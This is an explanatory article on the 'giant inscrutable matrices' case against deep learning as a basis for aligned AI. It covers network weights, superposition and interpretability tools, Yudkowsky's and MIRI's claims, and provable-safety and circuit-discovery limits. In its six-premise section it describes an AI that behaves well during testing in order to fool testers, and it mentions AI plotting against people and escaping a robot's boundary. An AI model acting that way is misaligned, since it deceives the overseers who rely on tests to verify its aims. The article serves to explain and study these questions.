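# The "giant inscrutable matrices" argument that deep learning is a bad basis for aligned AI

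## How a trained network stores what it has learned

The "giant inscrutable matrices" argument is an AI safety case against using deep learning, the method behind today's language models, as the basis for very capable AI. Deep learning produces enormous grids of numbers (matrices) that no person wrote. According to the argument, people cannot understand those numbers well enough, or soon enough, to ensure alignment, meaning that the system pursues what its developers intend, including in situations that did not occur in training. A large part of the dispute is whether people merely lack this understanding now, will gain it too late, or will never gain it.

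The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research and public outreach aimed at preventing human extinction from artificial superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president, are the argument's best-known proponents. They published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

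### Weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's weights form a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each input.

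The weights, a term that from here on usually includes the biases, stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers that the units produce while the network processes a particular input, so a language model computes new activations for each piece of text.

### A network with nine parameters

Take two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and ask for an output of 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and an output of 0 otherwise. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, a set of university lecture slides, reproduce a solution from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. It needs only two units between the inputs and the output:

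output = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

Unit A computes ReLU(x + y), and unit B computes ReLU(x + y − 1). Each has two incoming weights of 1 and a bias, which is 0 for A and −1 for B. The output multiplies A by 1 and B by −2 and adds a bias of 0. The network's nine parameters are therefore 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2 and 0.

| x | y | Unit A | Unit B | Output (A − 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
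| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A person can read this network. Unit A counts how many inputs are 1. Unit B is zero unless both are. The output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are 1, which brings it back to zero.

Multiplying B's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 changes the nine numbers to 1, 1, 3, 3, 0, −3, 1, −2/3, 0. On the input (1, 1), unit B now produces 3 instead of 1, but 3 × (−2/3) is still −2, and on the other three inputs B is zero in both networks. The two networks agree on every possible input, including fractions, because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that any positive multiplier works and that each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) can have a different one. Every ReLU network therefore belongs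 to an infinite family whose members have different weights but behave identically. Reordering the units of a layer, along with their connections, also changes the list of numbers but not the function, as Zhao, Walters and Yu note in their survey of such changes, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

A weight of 3 or −2/3 therefore has no meaning by itself. But the rescaled network is no harder to read, because the meaning is in relations among several numbers, and rescaling preserves those relations. The product of B's incoming and outgoing weights is −2 both before and after rescaling, and B still switches on where x + y passes 1.

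### Training

One can work out the −2 above by hand. Nobody can do the same for a network that translates Finnish or writes software, because nobody knows which values would do the job. Developers use gradient descent instead. The weights start out random, and 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, shows what that looks like in a network for recognising handwritten digits: given an image of a 3, the untrained network returns a mess. A loss function then scores how wrong the outputs are, and the procedure moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the score:

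new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η is a small step size. *Neural Networks I*, a set of course notes from Boston University, compares this to getting down a foggy mountain by finding the steepest way down, taking a few steps and looking again.

Suppose eight of the nine parameters above already have their correct values and B's outgoing weight is −1. On the input (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to −1.2 and the error drops to 0.64. Further steps move the weight closer to −2. In a real training run, all the weights change at once. For a language model, the loss usually measures how badly the network predicted the next fragment of text.

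Developers choose the architecture (how many layers there are, what kind they are and how they connect), the data and the loss. The training procedure sets the individual weights. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) compares this to growing a plant, where the grower picks the species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. It contrasts this with a video game, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so it is not only pessimists who make the plant comparison.

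Training on the same four examples can also produce a different solution. The network ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) also has nine parameters and gives all four right answers, but it measures how far apart the inputs are instead of counting them. On the input x = y = ½, which was not among the examples, the counting network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. The difference between the networks can be found by reading their weights but not by testing them on the four original inputs, which is much of the reason people worried about alignment want to read weights.

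### From nine numbers to 175 billion

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Someone who looked at one every second without stopping would need about 5,500 years to see them all. Larger models are now common, and in October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with a trillion parameters for anyone to download.

The numbers in a trained network are hard to understand partly because there are so many of them, and partly because they have to be interpreted together. Understanding unit B required looking at four numbers together: two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. A unit in one of GPT-3's layers takes in more than 12,000 numbers and sends its result to more than 12,000 places, and its contribution depends on what all of those inputs and destinations represent.

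Some changes to the weights of large models also leave their behaviour unchanged, though not all the same ones. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so multiplying by 3 and dividing by 3 no longer cancel exactly, but reordering units still works. Another such change is possible in the attention heads, which compute scores that determine how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. In its basic form, a head computes these scores from the product of two matrices, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that one can transform the first by any invertible matrix, apply the compensating transformation to the second, and get the same scores.

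### Why one neuron responds to several things

Single neurons sometimes carry a clear meaning, even if single weights are too small a unit to do so. In image-recognition networks, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle or to dog heads. But in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these shared some subtle property that might explain the response, and found the neuron tuned separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. They call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make the wiring hard to follow because when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

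The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by overlapping their representations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) produced this effect deliberately by training very small networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recover the original. In one case, the network had to compress five numbers into two. When all five were usually nonzero, it kept the two most important, represented at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each was zero most of the time, it kept more than two, and when nonzero values were rare enough, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

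Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one item is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbour gives 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the remaining two give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying ReLU removes the four false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. If two items that are not neighbours are present together, the direction between them initially reads 0.62 and the two true ones only 0.19 each, so the same steps remove both true readings and leave a false one. This error is rare if the items seldom occur together, so the network can store three extra items with little loss of accuracy.

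The same picture accounts for the cat-and-car neuron. The two neurons are the axes of the plane, and several of the five directions lean towards each axis, so a high value on one neuron could indicate any of several items. Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks act as noisy, compressed versions of much larger ones in which each item would have its own neuron, but they warn that it is very unclear how far results from toy networks carry over. A neuron can also have mixed meanings without superposition, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, because a network with room to spare could still spread each item over several neurons.

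### Features, circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. Because of superposition, its basic unit is usually a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted mixture of neurons, and only sometimes a single neuron. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction that stands for something recognisable. If **a** is the list of activations on an input and **d** is the direction, the feature's strength on that input is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. "Something recognisable" is imprecise. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions of a feature and leaned towards one, roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network, but did not commit to it.

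A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei's example is a car detector in an image network, which combines a signal for wheels low in the picture with other visual signals. The nine-parameter network is also a circuit, and its features are a count and a both-on signal.

Researchers have two common ways of finding features. One is to train a probe, which tests for a concept they have chosen in advance. For example, they collect activations from thousands of true and false sentences and train a small classifier to tell from the activations alone which kind of sentence the network was processing. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

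A sparse autoencoder needs no concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that takes the activations of the first, turns them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the numbers in the long list)

and the setting λ fixes how hard the procedure pushes the numbers towards zero. The hope is to undo the packing in the pentagon example, so that each entry in the long list corresponds to one item. The entries arrive without names. A person, or another AI model, has to look at the inputs on which an entry is active and propose a label, and by this method Amodei's company has found features for concepts as particular as "genres of music that express discontent".

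### Having the numbers and understanding them

Anyone with the hardware can download a model with a trillion weights, run it, record every activation and change any number to see what happens. Neuroscientists have no such complete access to a living brain. But this access doesn't explain how the model works, and people have publicly confused the two. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later conceded that the claim was false.

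The same page uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as its standard of real understanding. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing a number would do. The nine-parameter network meets that standard, but people completely understand only the arithmetic of a large language model. *A Full Description of an LLM*, on the same website, describes how Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, works. Yudkowsky and Soares use the description to show how far modern AIs are grown rather than crafted. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they add that a person could know everything about the weights, the activations and gradient descent and still be perplexed when a model did something unexpected. They compare this to describing a car's differential, the gearing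 that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, in terms of quantum fields. The description may be correct in every detail and still not explain what the gears do.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* disputes MIRI's conclusion that AI developers should look for an alternative to deep learning, but it begins by granting that the raw blocks of numbers are completely unintelligible. Its example block measures 4096 by 512 by 1024, or about two billion entries.

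## What Yudkowsky and MIRI have claimed, and how strongly

Someone who says that nobody can read a large neural network may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that nobody can yet say what such a network is computing. A stronger claim is that enough science would make these networks understandable, but they will become dangerous before that science exists. The strongest is that they are unreadable in principle, so no method could ever recover what a large trained network is aiming at.

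Different evidence counts against each claim. An adequate reading of a large network today would refute the claim that networks are currently unread. The claim that they are unreadable in time is a forecast that interpretability research will not keep up with AI progress, so a person can welcome every discovery in the field and still believe it. Someone who thinks networks are merely unread has a reason to fund interpretability research, and someone who thinks they are unreadable in time also has a reason to slow AI down. But someone who thinks they are unreadable in principle should regard the research money as wasted and look for another kind of AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI's recommendations are therefore a clue to which claim they meant.

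### The chat of September 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from mostly anonymous guests in an online chat about AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). The transcript came out that November. Asked how he felt about the AI safety community, he replied "Very grim" and listed a few exceptions. One was Chris Olah, whose team had found the curve detectors and the cat-and-car neuron in image networks. But Olah, he wrote, "is going to get far too little done far too late." He expected that people facing a dangerous AGI would have an interesting picture of the attention pattern in "layer 47" but no answer to the question that mattered, "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not".

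In the next sentence he called Olah exceptional in the field for attempting work "on a pathway to anything important at all". The verdict therefore belongs under "unreadable in time", because "too little" and "too late" are complaints about amount and timing, and he would not have described an impossible project as a pathway.

A guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that he valued decades of work on small problems no less than the guest did, but suspected that the guest simply expected more time and an easier task. He predicted "a completely inscrutable model that would kill us all if turned up further" (given more computing power), along with a stack of papers that had never got past small problems.

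Yudkowsky gave no deadline for alignment work. He described a race in which N years of that work would have to be good enough for whatever AGI existed after N years. In a passage that accompanies the transcript, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85% and added that news that a group was close to building it might come in 20 years or in two. Yudkowsky expected other groups to build AGI within three months to two years of the first, so even a careful leader would have little time to study its system before a careless rival caught up.

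Yudkowsky used an early version of the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" in this chat. Replying to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who hoped to constrain AI with mathematical proofs, he wrote of "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers" (floating-point is the format in which computers store fractions). He introduced this with the words "right now", describing the AI of 2021.

### Item 25 and the disclaimer above it

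In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. In item 25, the first of a group about interpretability, he wrote that people have "no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices and tensors" (a tensor is a block of numbers that can have more than two dimensions). He added that interesting graphs of a model's attention don't help if the question is "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

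By itself, item 25 is a claim that no one currently understands what happens inside these networks. Its closing question sets a lower standard for understanding one than it might seem, because the question is only about the system's plans. A method could answer it while leaving most of the weights unexplained, which would be far less understanding than Deep Blue's engineers had of their program.

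Near the top of the list, Yudkowsky wrote that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He added that ordinary human science could overcome every difficulty on the list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He imagined a textbook from a century in the future containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work robustly, and wrote that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also set a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AGI that performed some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

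The disclaimer covers every difficulty in the list, including item 25, so quoting that item as a claim of unreadability in principle misreads it. But the disclaimer makes little practical difference, because Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody has the hundred years or the retries. He argued that the first failure with a sufficiently powerful system would be the last. The list as a whole therefore belongs under "unreadable in time".

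The disclaimer also leaves open what the textbook would contain. It might explain how to read the matrices, how to make AI without them, or how to train a network so reliably that nobody needed to read it. The example he offered to machine-learning researchers was a repair within deep learning. For decades most neural networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, while later ones used ReLU. Gradient descent adjusts an early layer using an error signal passed back through the later ones, and each layer multiplies that signal by the slope of its function. A sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so ignoring the weights, ten layers can shrink the signal about a million times. ReLU's slope is 1 wherever its input is positive. This very simple change made deep networks far easier to train, but they were still giant matrices. Taken literally, the example suggests looking for missing tricks and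 keeping the networks.

Item 33 is in some tension with the disclaimer. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the contents of a network are very likely alien and would not translate well into human thought "even if we could see past the giant wall of floating-point numbers". This is the closest he came in the list to claiming that networks are unreadable in principle, because better tools for reading them would not remove the obstacle. He still hedged the claim with "very likely" and "translate well".

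MIRI has since put a revised version of the list on its own site. It has a new opening, and "pivotal use" has mostly replaced "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. The wording of the disclaimer is almost unchanged.

### A tweet about 175 billion numbers

In a 2022 tweet, Yudkowsky also put GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, in the inscrutable category and suggested that mortal humans had no hope of aligning it. He seems to have been contrasting it with some better kind of AI, but readers could not work out which. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, guessed that Yudkowsky meant a clean functional program with careful comments explaining the assumptions and decision rules that make it intelligent, based on the sort of program Wyeth remembered reading from MIRI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety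 researcher, replied in a comment that he did not understand Yudkowsky's thinking in the tweet, and noted that Yudkowsky had written similar things elsewhere.

Byrnes later considered what the tweet would mean with the stress on different words. If the problem is "billion", a smaller number should help, but 175,000 parameters could hardly hold what an adult knows, since the average adult knows 20,000 words. Replacing the matrices with a diagram of 175 billion unlabelled arrows would not help either. If the stress is on "inscrutable", the tweet may mean only that interpretability has not advanced far enough, which is the claim that networks are currently unread. If it is on "mortal humans", Yudkowsky may have thought that masses of unreadable numbers were an inevitable part of AGI, and that people should stop until there are smarter people. Byrnes doubted this last reading because he had the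 impression that Yudkowsky regards the numbers as a bad decision that developers could have avoided. He also allowed that it might just be an offhand tweet. The tweet is weak evidence for any of the three strengths.

Other readers proposed a more modest version of the alternative, in which the AI would learn facts instead of having them written in by hand. It might end up with a billion concepts, but its learning procedure would store each one in a known format for a known use. On this version, the objection is to how deep learning stores knowledge rather than how much it stores.

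### The TIME article and the quarrel over "no idea"

In a TIME article published on March 29, 2023, Yudkowsky said that an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He wrote that people could "in principle" survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that it would take precision, preparation and further scientific advances, "and probably not having AI systems composed of giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers."

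Of these statements, this one comes closest to the thesis that deep learning is a bad basis for aligned AI, because it lists a different kind of system among the conditions for survival. But the word "probably" leaves some chance that people could survive building a superhuman AI out of matrices, and someone who thought the matrices were unreadable in principle would have little reason to allow that chance. Elsewhere in the article, Yudkowsky emphasized time. He noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He also wrote that progress in AI capabilities was running "vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in understanding the systems.

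Yudkowsky was blunter in an aside about whether AI systems might be conscious. He wrote that nobody can tell, because "we have no idea how to decode anything that goes on" in the arrays. Readers of the article argued online about whether this was already false.

One reader wrote that Yudkowsky must know the claim was untrue, since researchers had published partial analyses of neural networks and ways of controlling them in fine detail. The reader added that if Yudkowsky thought this work unhelpful, he should say so rather than speak as though it did not exist. Another took the missing caveat as a sign that Yudkowsky could not change his mind in response to evidence. His defenders answered that they struggled to name any other technology that people had built but understood so little, and that this ignorance is the reason for doing interpretability research. A few thought that someone with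 a rare chance to address the general public should keep the message simple, even if that meant losing some nuance.

Part of the dispute was over how much people must know about large networks before it is false to say they have "no idea" how the networks work. A defender said that Yudkowsky had never made the false claim that interpretability had made no progress, and had publicly praised Olah's work. But the defender argued that people do have approximately zero idea how large networks do what they do, because nobody could write by hand the algorithms that a model has learned. A critic replied that this test is too strict. He knew quite a lot about the video game *Borderlands 3*, and could alter his saved games with some instruction, but he could not have created the game even with a team. People likewise know a good deal about cars and brains without being able to build one from scratch.

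The critics were right about the sentence as printed, because "anything" is a universal claim and the curve detectors of 2020 refute it. Yudkowsky evidently did not believe it literally either. He had praised Olah's work in the chat of September 2021, and in the same aside in TIME he wrote of "how little insight we have", which implies that we have some. The hand-coding defence also fails, for the reason the critic gave. Item 25 contains a better defence. In March 2023 nobody could inspect GPT-4 and say whether it was planning anything, and a curve detector does not help with that. The argument about alignment requires only this narrower claim. Yudkowsky could also have added the caveat in a few words, as Amodei did in 2025. Amodei, who also describes looking inside these systems and finding "vast matrices of billions of numbers", wrote that people have "no idea, at a specific or precise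 level" why a model makes its choices.

By that spring the phrase had become common on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objected to the word "inscrutable", arguing that it describes people's knowledge of a thing but is easily mistaken for a property of the thing. An astronomer in 1600 might have spoken of the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars and told his students to look elsewhere, but Kepler discovered his laws using Tycho Brahe's bulky tables of observations. This is an objection to concluding that nobody could read the matrices because nobody has. It doesn't affect the other two claims, which are explicitly about what people know and when they will know it.

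In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone somewhat beyond where he had expected this approach to AI to scale. He said he did not know what would happen if someone built GPT-5, though he thought it more likely than not that it wouldn't end the world. So he was confident that understanding would come too late, but quite unsure when the deadline was. Those views are consistent if he expected interpretability to come decades too late, as the guess in TIME implies, rather than just a few years.

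### The 2025 book and its supplement

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and anything like the current understanding of AI. The claim does not cover a superintelligence built with different techniques or a much better understanding, so it does not require that neural networks be unreadable in principle.

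In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has covered between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the distance to being able to deal with AI's biggest problems. They also say, without having calculated it, that the field has less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had of Deep Blue. Together, these figures imply that the understanding needed is less than a twentieth of the Deep Blue level if the field has covered 1/50th of the distance, but could be as much as five times the Deep Blue level if it has covered only 1/5,000th. The guesses are too rough to show whether Yudkowsky and Soares would want an explanation of every number in a model.

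The supplement also describes an interpretability result that impressed Yudkowsky. In late 2024, many language models said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, had recorded which sentences and words most strongly excited each position in the activations of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and had trained a second AI to summarise those records in English. They then asked Llama which number was bigger and looked at which positions were most active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of these had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, Llama gave the right answer.

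Yudkowsky writes that he applauded as soon as the demonstration ended, because he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a model's thinking and remove it to fix a mistake. He adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The researchers had learned something about the associations of millions of positions, but not everything that any single position means. The result brought nobody closer to knowing how language models talk like people, which no AI had been able to do for decades. He and Soares compare the field's progress to climbing one more foot up a thousand-foot mountain.

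Yudkowsky and Soares say interpretability is behind because it is both neglected and difficult. They estimate that in early 2025 it had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. They also think interpretability researchers understand AIs less well than neuroscientists understand brains, even though they have far better access to what they study. Most interpretability work focuses on activations, which give evidence about what a model is thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is harder to work out why the model is thinking that, which would require reading the weights.

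Their summary is that each generation of models is so much more complex than the last that it is "hard to see interpretability ever catching up at the current pace". This is a forecast that a change of pace could overturn, although the word "ever" makes it sound like a claim that networks are unreadable in principle. About ten years before the book, they told a large philanthropic foundation that if it could find a way to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, it absolutely should, and they write that they would still recommend this. They would not give that advice if they believed that no method could ever read a network. The recommendation is better evidence of this than the 2022 disclaimer, because it concerns interpretability directly and the disclaimer was about alignment in general.

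### A bet on the end of 2026

Yudkowsky has also put a version of the claim up for betting. His prediction-market question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern …*, is about large language models and was open by the spring of 2023. To count, a pattern must have a meaning that "would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006".

Yudkowsky illustrated the condition with the work of researchers who had reported finding where a model called GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France. By editing that part of the model, they could make it behave as though the tower were in Rome, even when giving directions from Berlin. He thought early AI programmers could and did write this sort of fact into their programs by hand. Finding it inside a network shows where the network stores something familiar, and he wanted to know whether anyone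 would find something that people had not already thought of.

This is a narrower version of the claim that networks are currently unread, and it doesn't conflict with the successes that critics of the TIME article had in mind. One weakness is that someone must decide what would have been unfamiliar in 2006, and a participant in the 2023 dispute complained that the wording made it very easy to move the goalposts. In May 2026 the market put the chance of a yes at 26%. That low probability may reflect either slow progress or a demanding question.

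### Whether deep learning is the worst option or only a bad one

None of these texts ranks deep learning below every alternative. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said he had "a few stupid ideas" he would like to investigate in machine learning if he had trustworthy colleagues and could keep the results secret. He also warned Omohundro that a more readable format would not be enough. Representations that a machine learned by itself would come without comments and would not exactly match human concepts or reality, and people would still be "not nearly out of the woods". He therefore probably did not think the matrices were the whole problem.

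Someone writing on MIRI's behalf has put its position more strongly, saying that the institute thinks AI made with current deep learning can't be aligned, and that it therefore looked for approaches that could make alignment possible, though it expected to fail. That research programme, which MIRI announced in 2018, had little success. According to another defence of the institute's record, alignment would be hard even for a machine made of nuts and bolts that its builders thoroughly understood, and deep learning makes it harder because developers grow their systems instead of crafting them.

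The closest claim in these texts to "deep learning is the worst option" is the remark that experts understand brains better than they understand AIs. But this compares what people know today, after studying brains for far longer, and does not rank the designs. The position that fits all the texts is that deep learning is worse than a design whose workings people understood, and too bad to rely on. That is compatible with 1a3orn's view that matrices are the easiest to understand of the known ways to produce general intelligence, because even the easiest may not be understandable enough.

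### The argument in six premises

The case that deep learning is a bad basis for aligned AI, assembled from these statements, has the following premises.

1. Nobody understands large networks now. More exactly, nobody can inspect one and determine whether it is planning something its developers would not want.

2. Nobody will understand them that well before they become dangerous. This is a forecast, and both the thirty years or more in TIME and the 1/50th to 1/5,000th in the book's supplement are guesses.

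3. Developers therefore cannot verify what a network is aiming at. Watching its behaviour is no substitute, Yudkowsky argued in the 2022 list, because a system with other aims might behave well on purpose in order to fool its testers. Even without any deceit, two networks can agree on every test and differ elsewhere, as the two nine-parameter networks did on the input (½, ½).

4. Other designs would be more readable. Without this premise the argument is a reason not to build very capable AI at all, and it gives no grounds for preferring another method to deep learning.

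5. The ideas inside a network are alien, so that people who had decoded the numbers might still not follow the thinking. This is the one premise that pushes the argument towards unreadability in principle.

6. Reading alone would not save anyone. Developers who discover that a network is planning to kill people do not thereby learn how to make an equally powerful one that isn't. This would hold for a more readable design too, so it does not count against deep learning in particular. Its role is to answer those who think that enough money for interpretability would solve the problem.

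## Whether anything about a trained network's aims could be proved

In the online chat of September 2021, Steve Omohundro proposed that nobody should run an AI system without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within safe limits. He argued that existing logical languages can describe computer hardware, programs and the laws of physics. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. A checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, is about 500 lines long and quickly verifies the library's 38,000 theorems. An early AI prover could already prove 56% of them, and Omohundro expected similar systems to prove anything a mathematician can prove in a day. Computers could then be set up to run only AI software that came with a valid proof. He and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, set out the plan at greater length in *Provably safe systems* (2023).

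Yudkowsky questioned what the theorem would state, asking, "What the heck would it say?" Omohundro had pointed to interval computation, a way of proving bounds on arithmetic with inexact numbers. Yudkowsky wanted to know how anyone would get from error bounds on matrix multiplication to what a mind is trying to do. He added that floating-point error was never what was going to kill anyone. For the same reason, he warned that more readable representations would not be enough, since they would still come without comments on what each part referred to in the world.

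### What a proof about numbers leaves out

Interval computation can prove bounds on the output of the nine-parameter network from the first section, ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). If x and y are each between 0 and 1, then x + y is between 0 and 2, so unit A is between 0 and 2 and unit B is between 0 and 1. The output, A − 2B, must therefore be between −2 and 2. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs, but the bound is loose, since the output actually stays between 0 and 1. The interval method misses this because it treats A and B as independent, when B is large only if A is large too.

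Someone who understood the network could prove the tighter bound. But if the network's output unlocks a door, neither bound determines who should be let in.

Omohundro replied that safety is a matter of constraining behaviour, and gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Suppose a simple controller, separate from the robot's neural network, cuts the motors whenever the robot comes within 2 metres of the boundary. If the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and it stops within half a second of the cut, it travels at most another half metre, so it never gets closer than 1.5 metres to the boundary. This proof assumes only that the position sensor and brakes work. It therefore holds for any network, including one that nobody can read, which is the great attraction of Omohundro's approach.

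For the same reason, the theorem gives no information about the network's aims. It holds equally for a robot that is content in the garden and one that keeps trying to escape. A robot that stays on the premises can also still poison its owner. Ruling that out by proof would require a formula for harm and a model of everything through which the robot could cause it. An anonymous participant in the chat pointed out that running an algorithm can have effects far beyond its specification. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey of the problem, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that such a proof would also rest on current physics, which physicists may revise.

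### Rice's theorem and finite networks

People sometimes argue that computer science has already ruled out proofs about what an AI will do, usually on the basis of Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

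Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program ever prints the word "attack". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if P finishes. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

But the theorem only rules out a method that works on all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, and with enormous effort they have done so for seL4, the core of an operating system. The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of multiplications on its input and stops. If the length of the input is limited, there are finitely many inputs, and trying them all always gives the right answer.

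No one could check a network like GPT-3 on every possible input. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 fragments of text, each from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about 10^9,628 inputs of full length, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. An AI agent that writes notes to itself and runs in a loop is closer to the programs with unlimited memory that Rice's theorem covers, but its computer still has finite memory, so the obstacle is again the number of cases to check.

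Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic about what can be proved about finite machines. They argue that if a safety property of such a machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may well find that way. This holds for properties that someone has managed to state in logic, but only if a proof may be of any length, even a check of 10^9,628 cases. A system could be safe and still have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. Omohundro had conceded in the chat that a proof might be large and hard to find.

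### The cost of finding a circuit

If a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour, nobody needs to try every input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find such neurons in multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks of which the nine-parameter network is a tiny example. One of their problems starts with a network, a single input and a number u. The task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or to report that none exists. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one is harder because even 100 neurons have about 10^30 subsets.

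Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Keeping the network shallow does not help, and neither does accepting a circuit that is a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest, or a method that is only right with high probability.

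Questions about aims are harder still, because they concern what a network would do on inputs people haven't tried. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a candidate circuit is difficult, and the problem falls in a class that computer scientists think is harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain why circuits often look right on a test set and then fail elsewhere.

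Some weaker questions are easy to answer. Researchers can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces an output and contains at least one neuron it needs, by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes and then putting the last one back. The result may include many useless neurons, but Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method gets interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. It is also easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another. But to find a "plotting" neuron this way, researchers would need examples in which they already knew the network was plotting.

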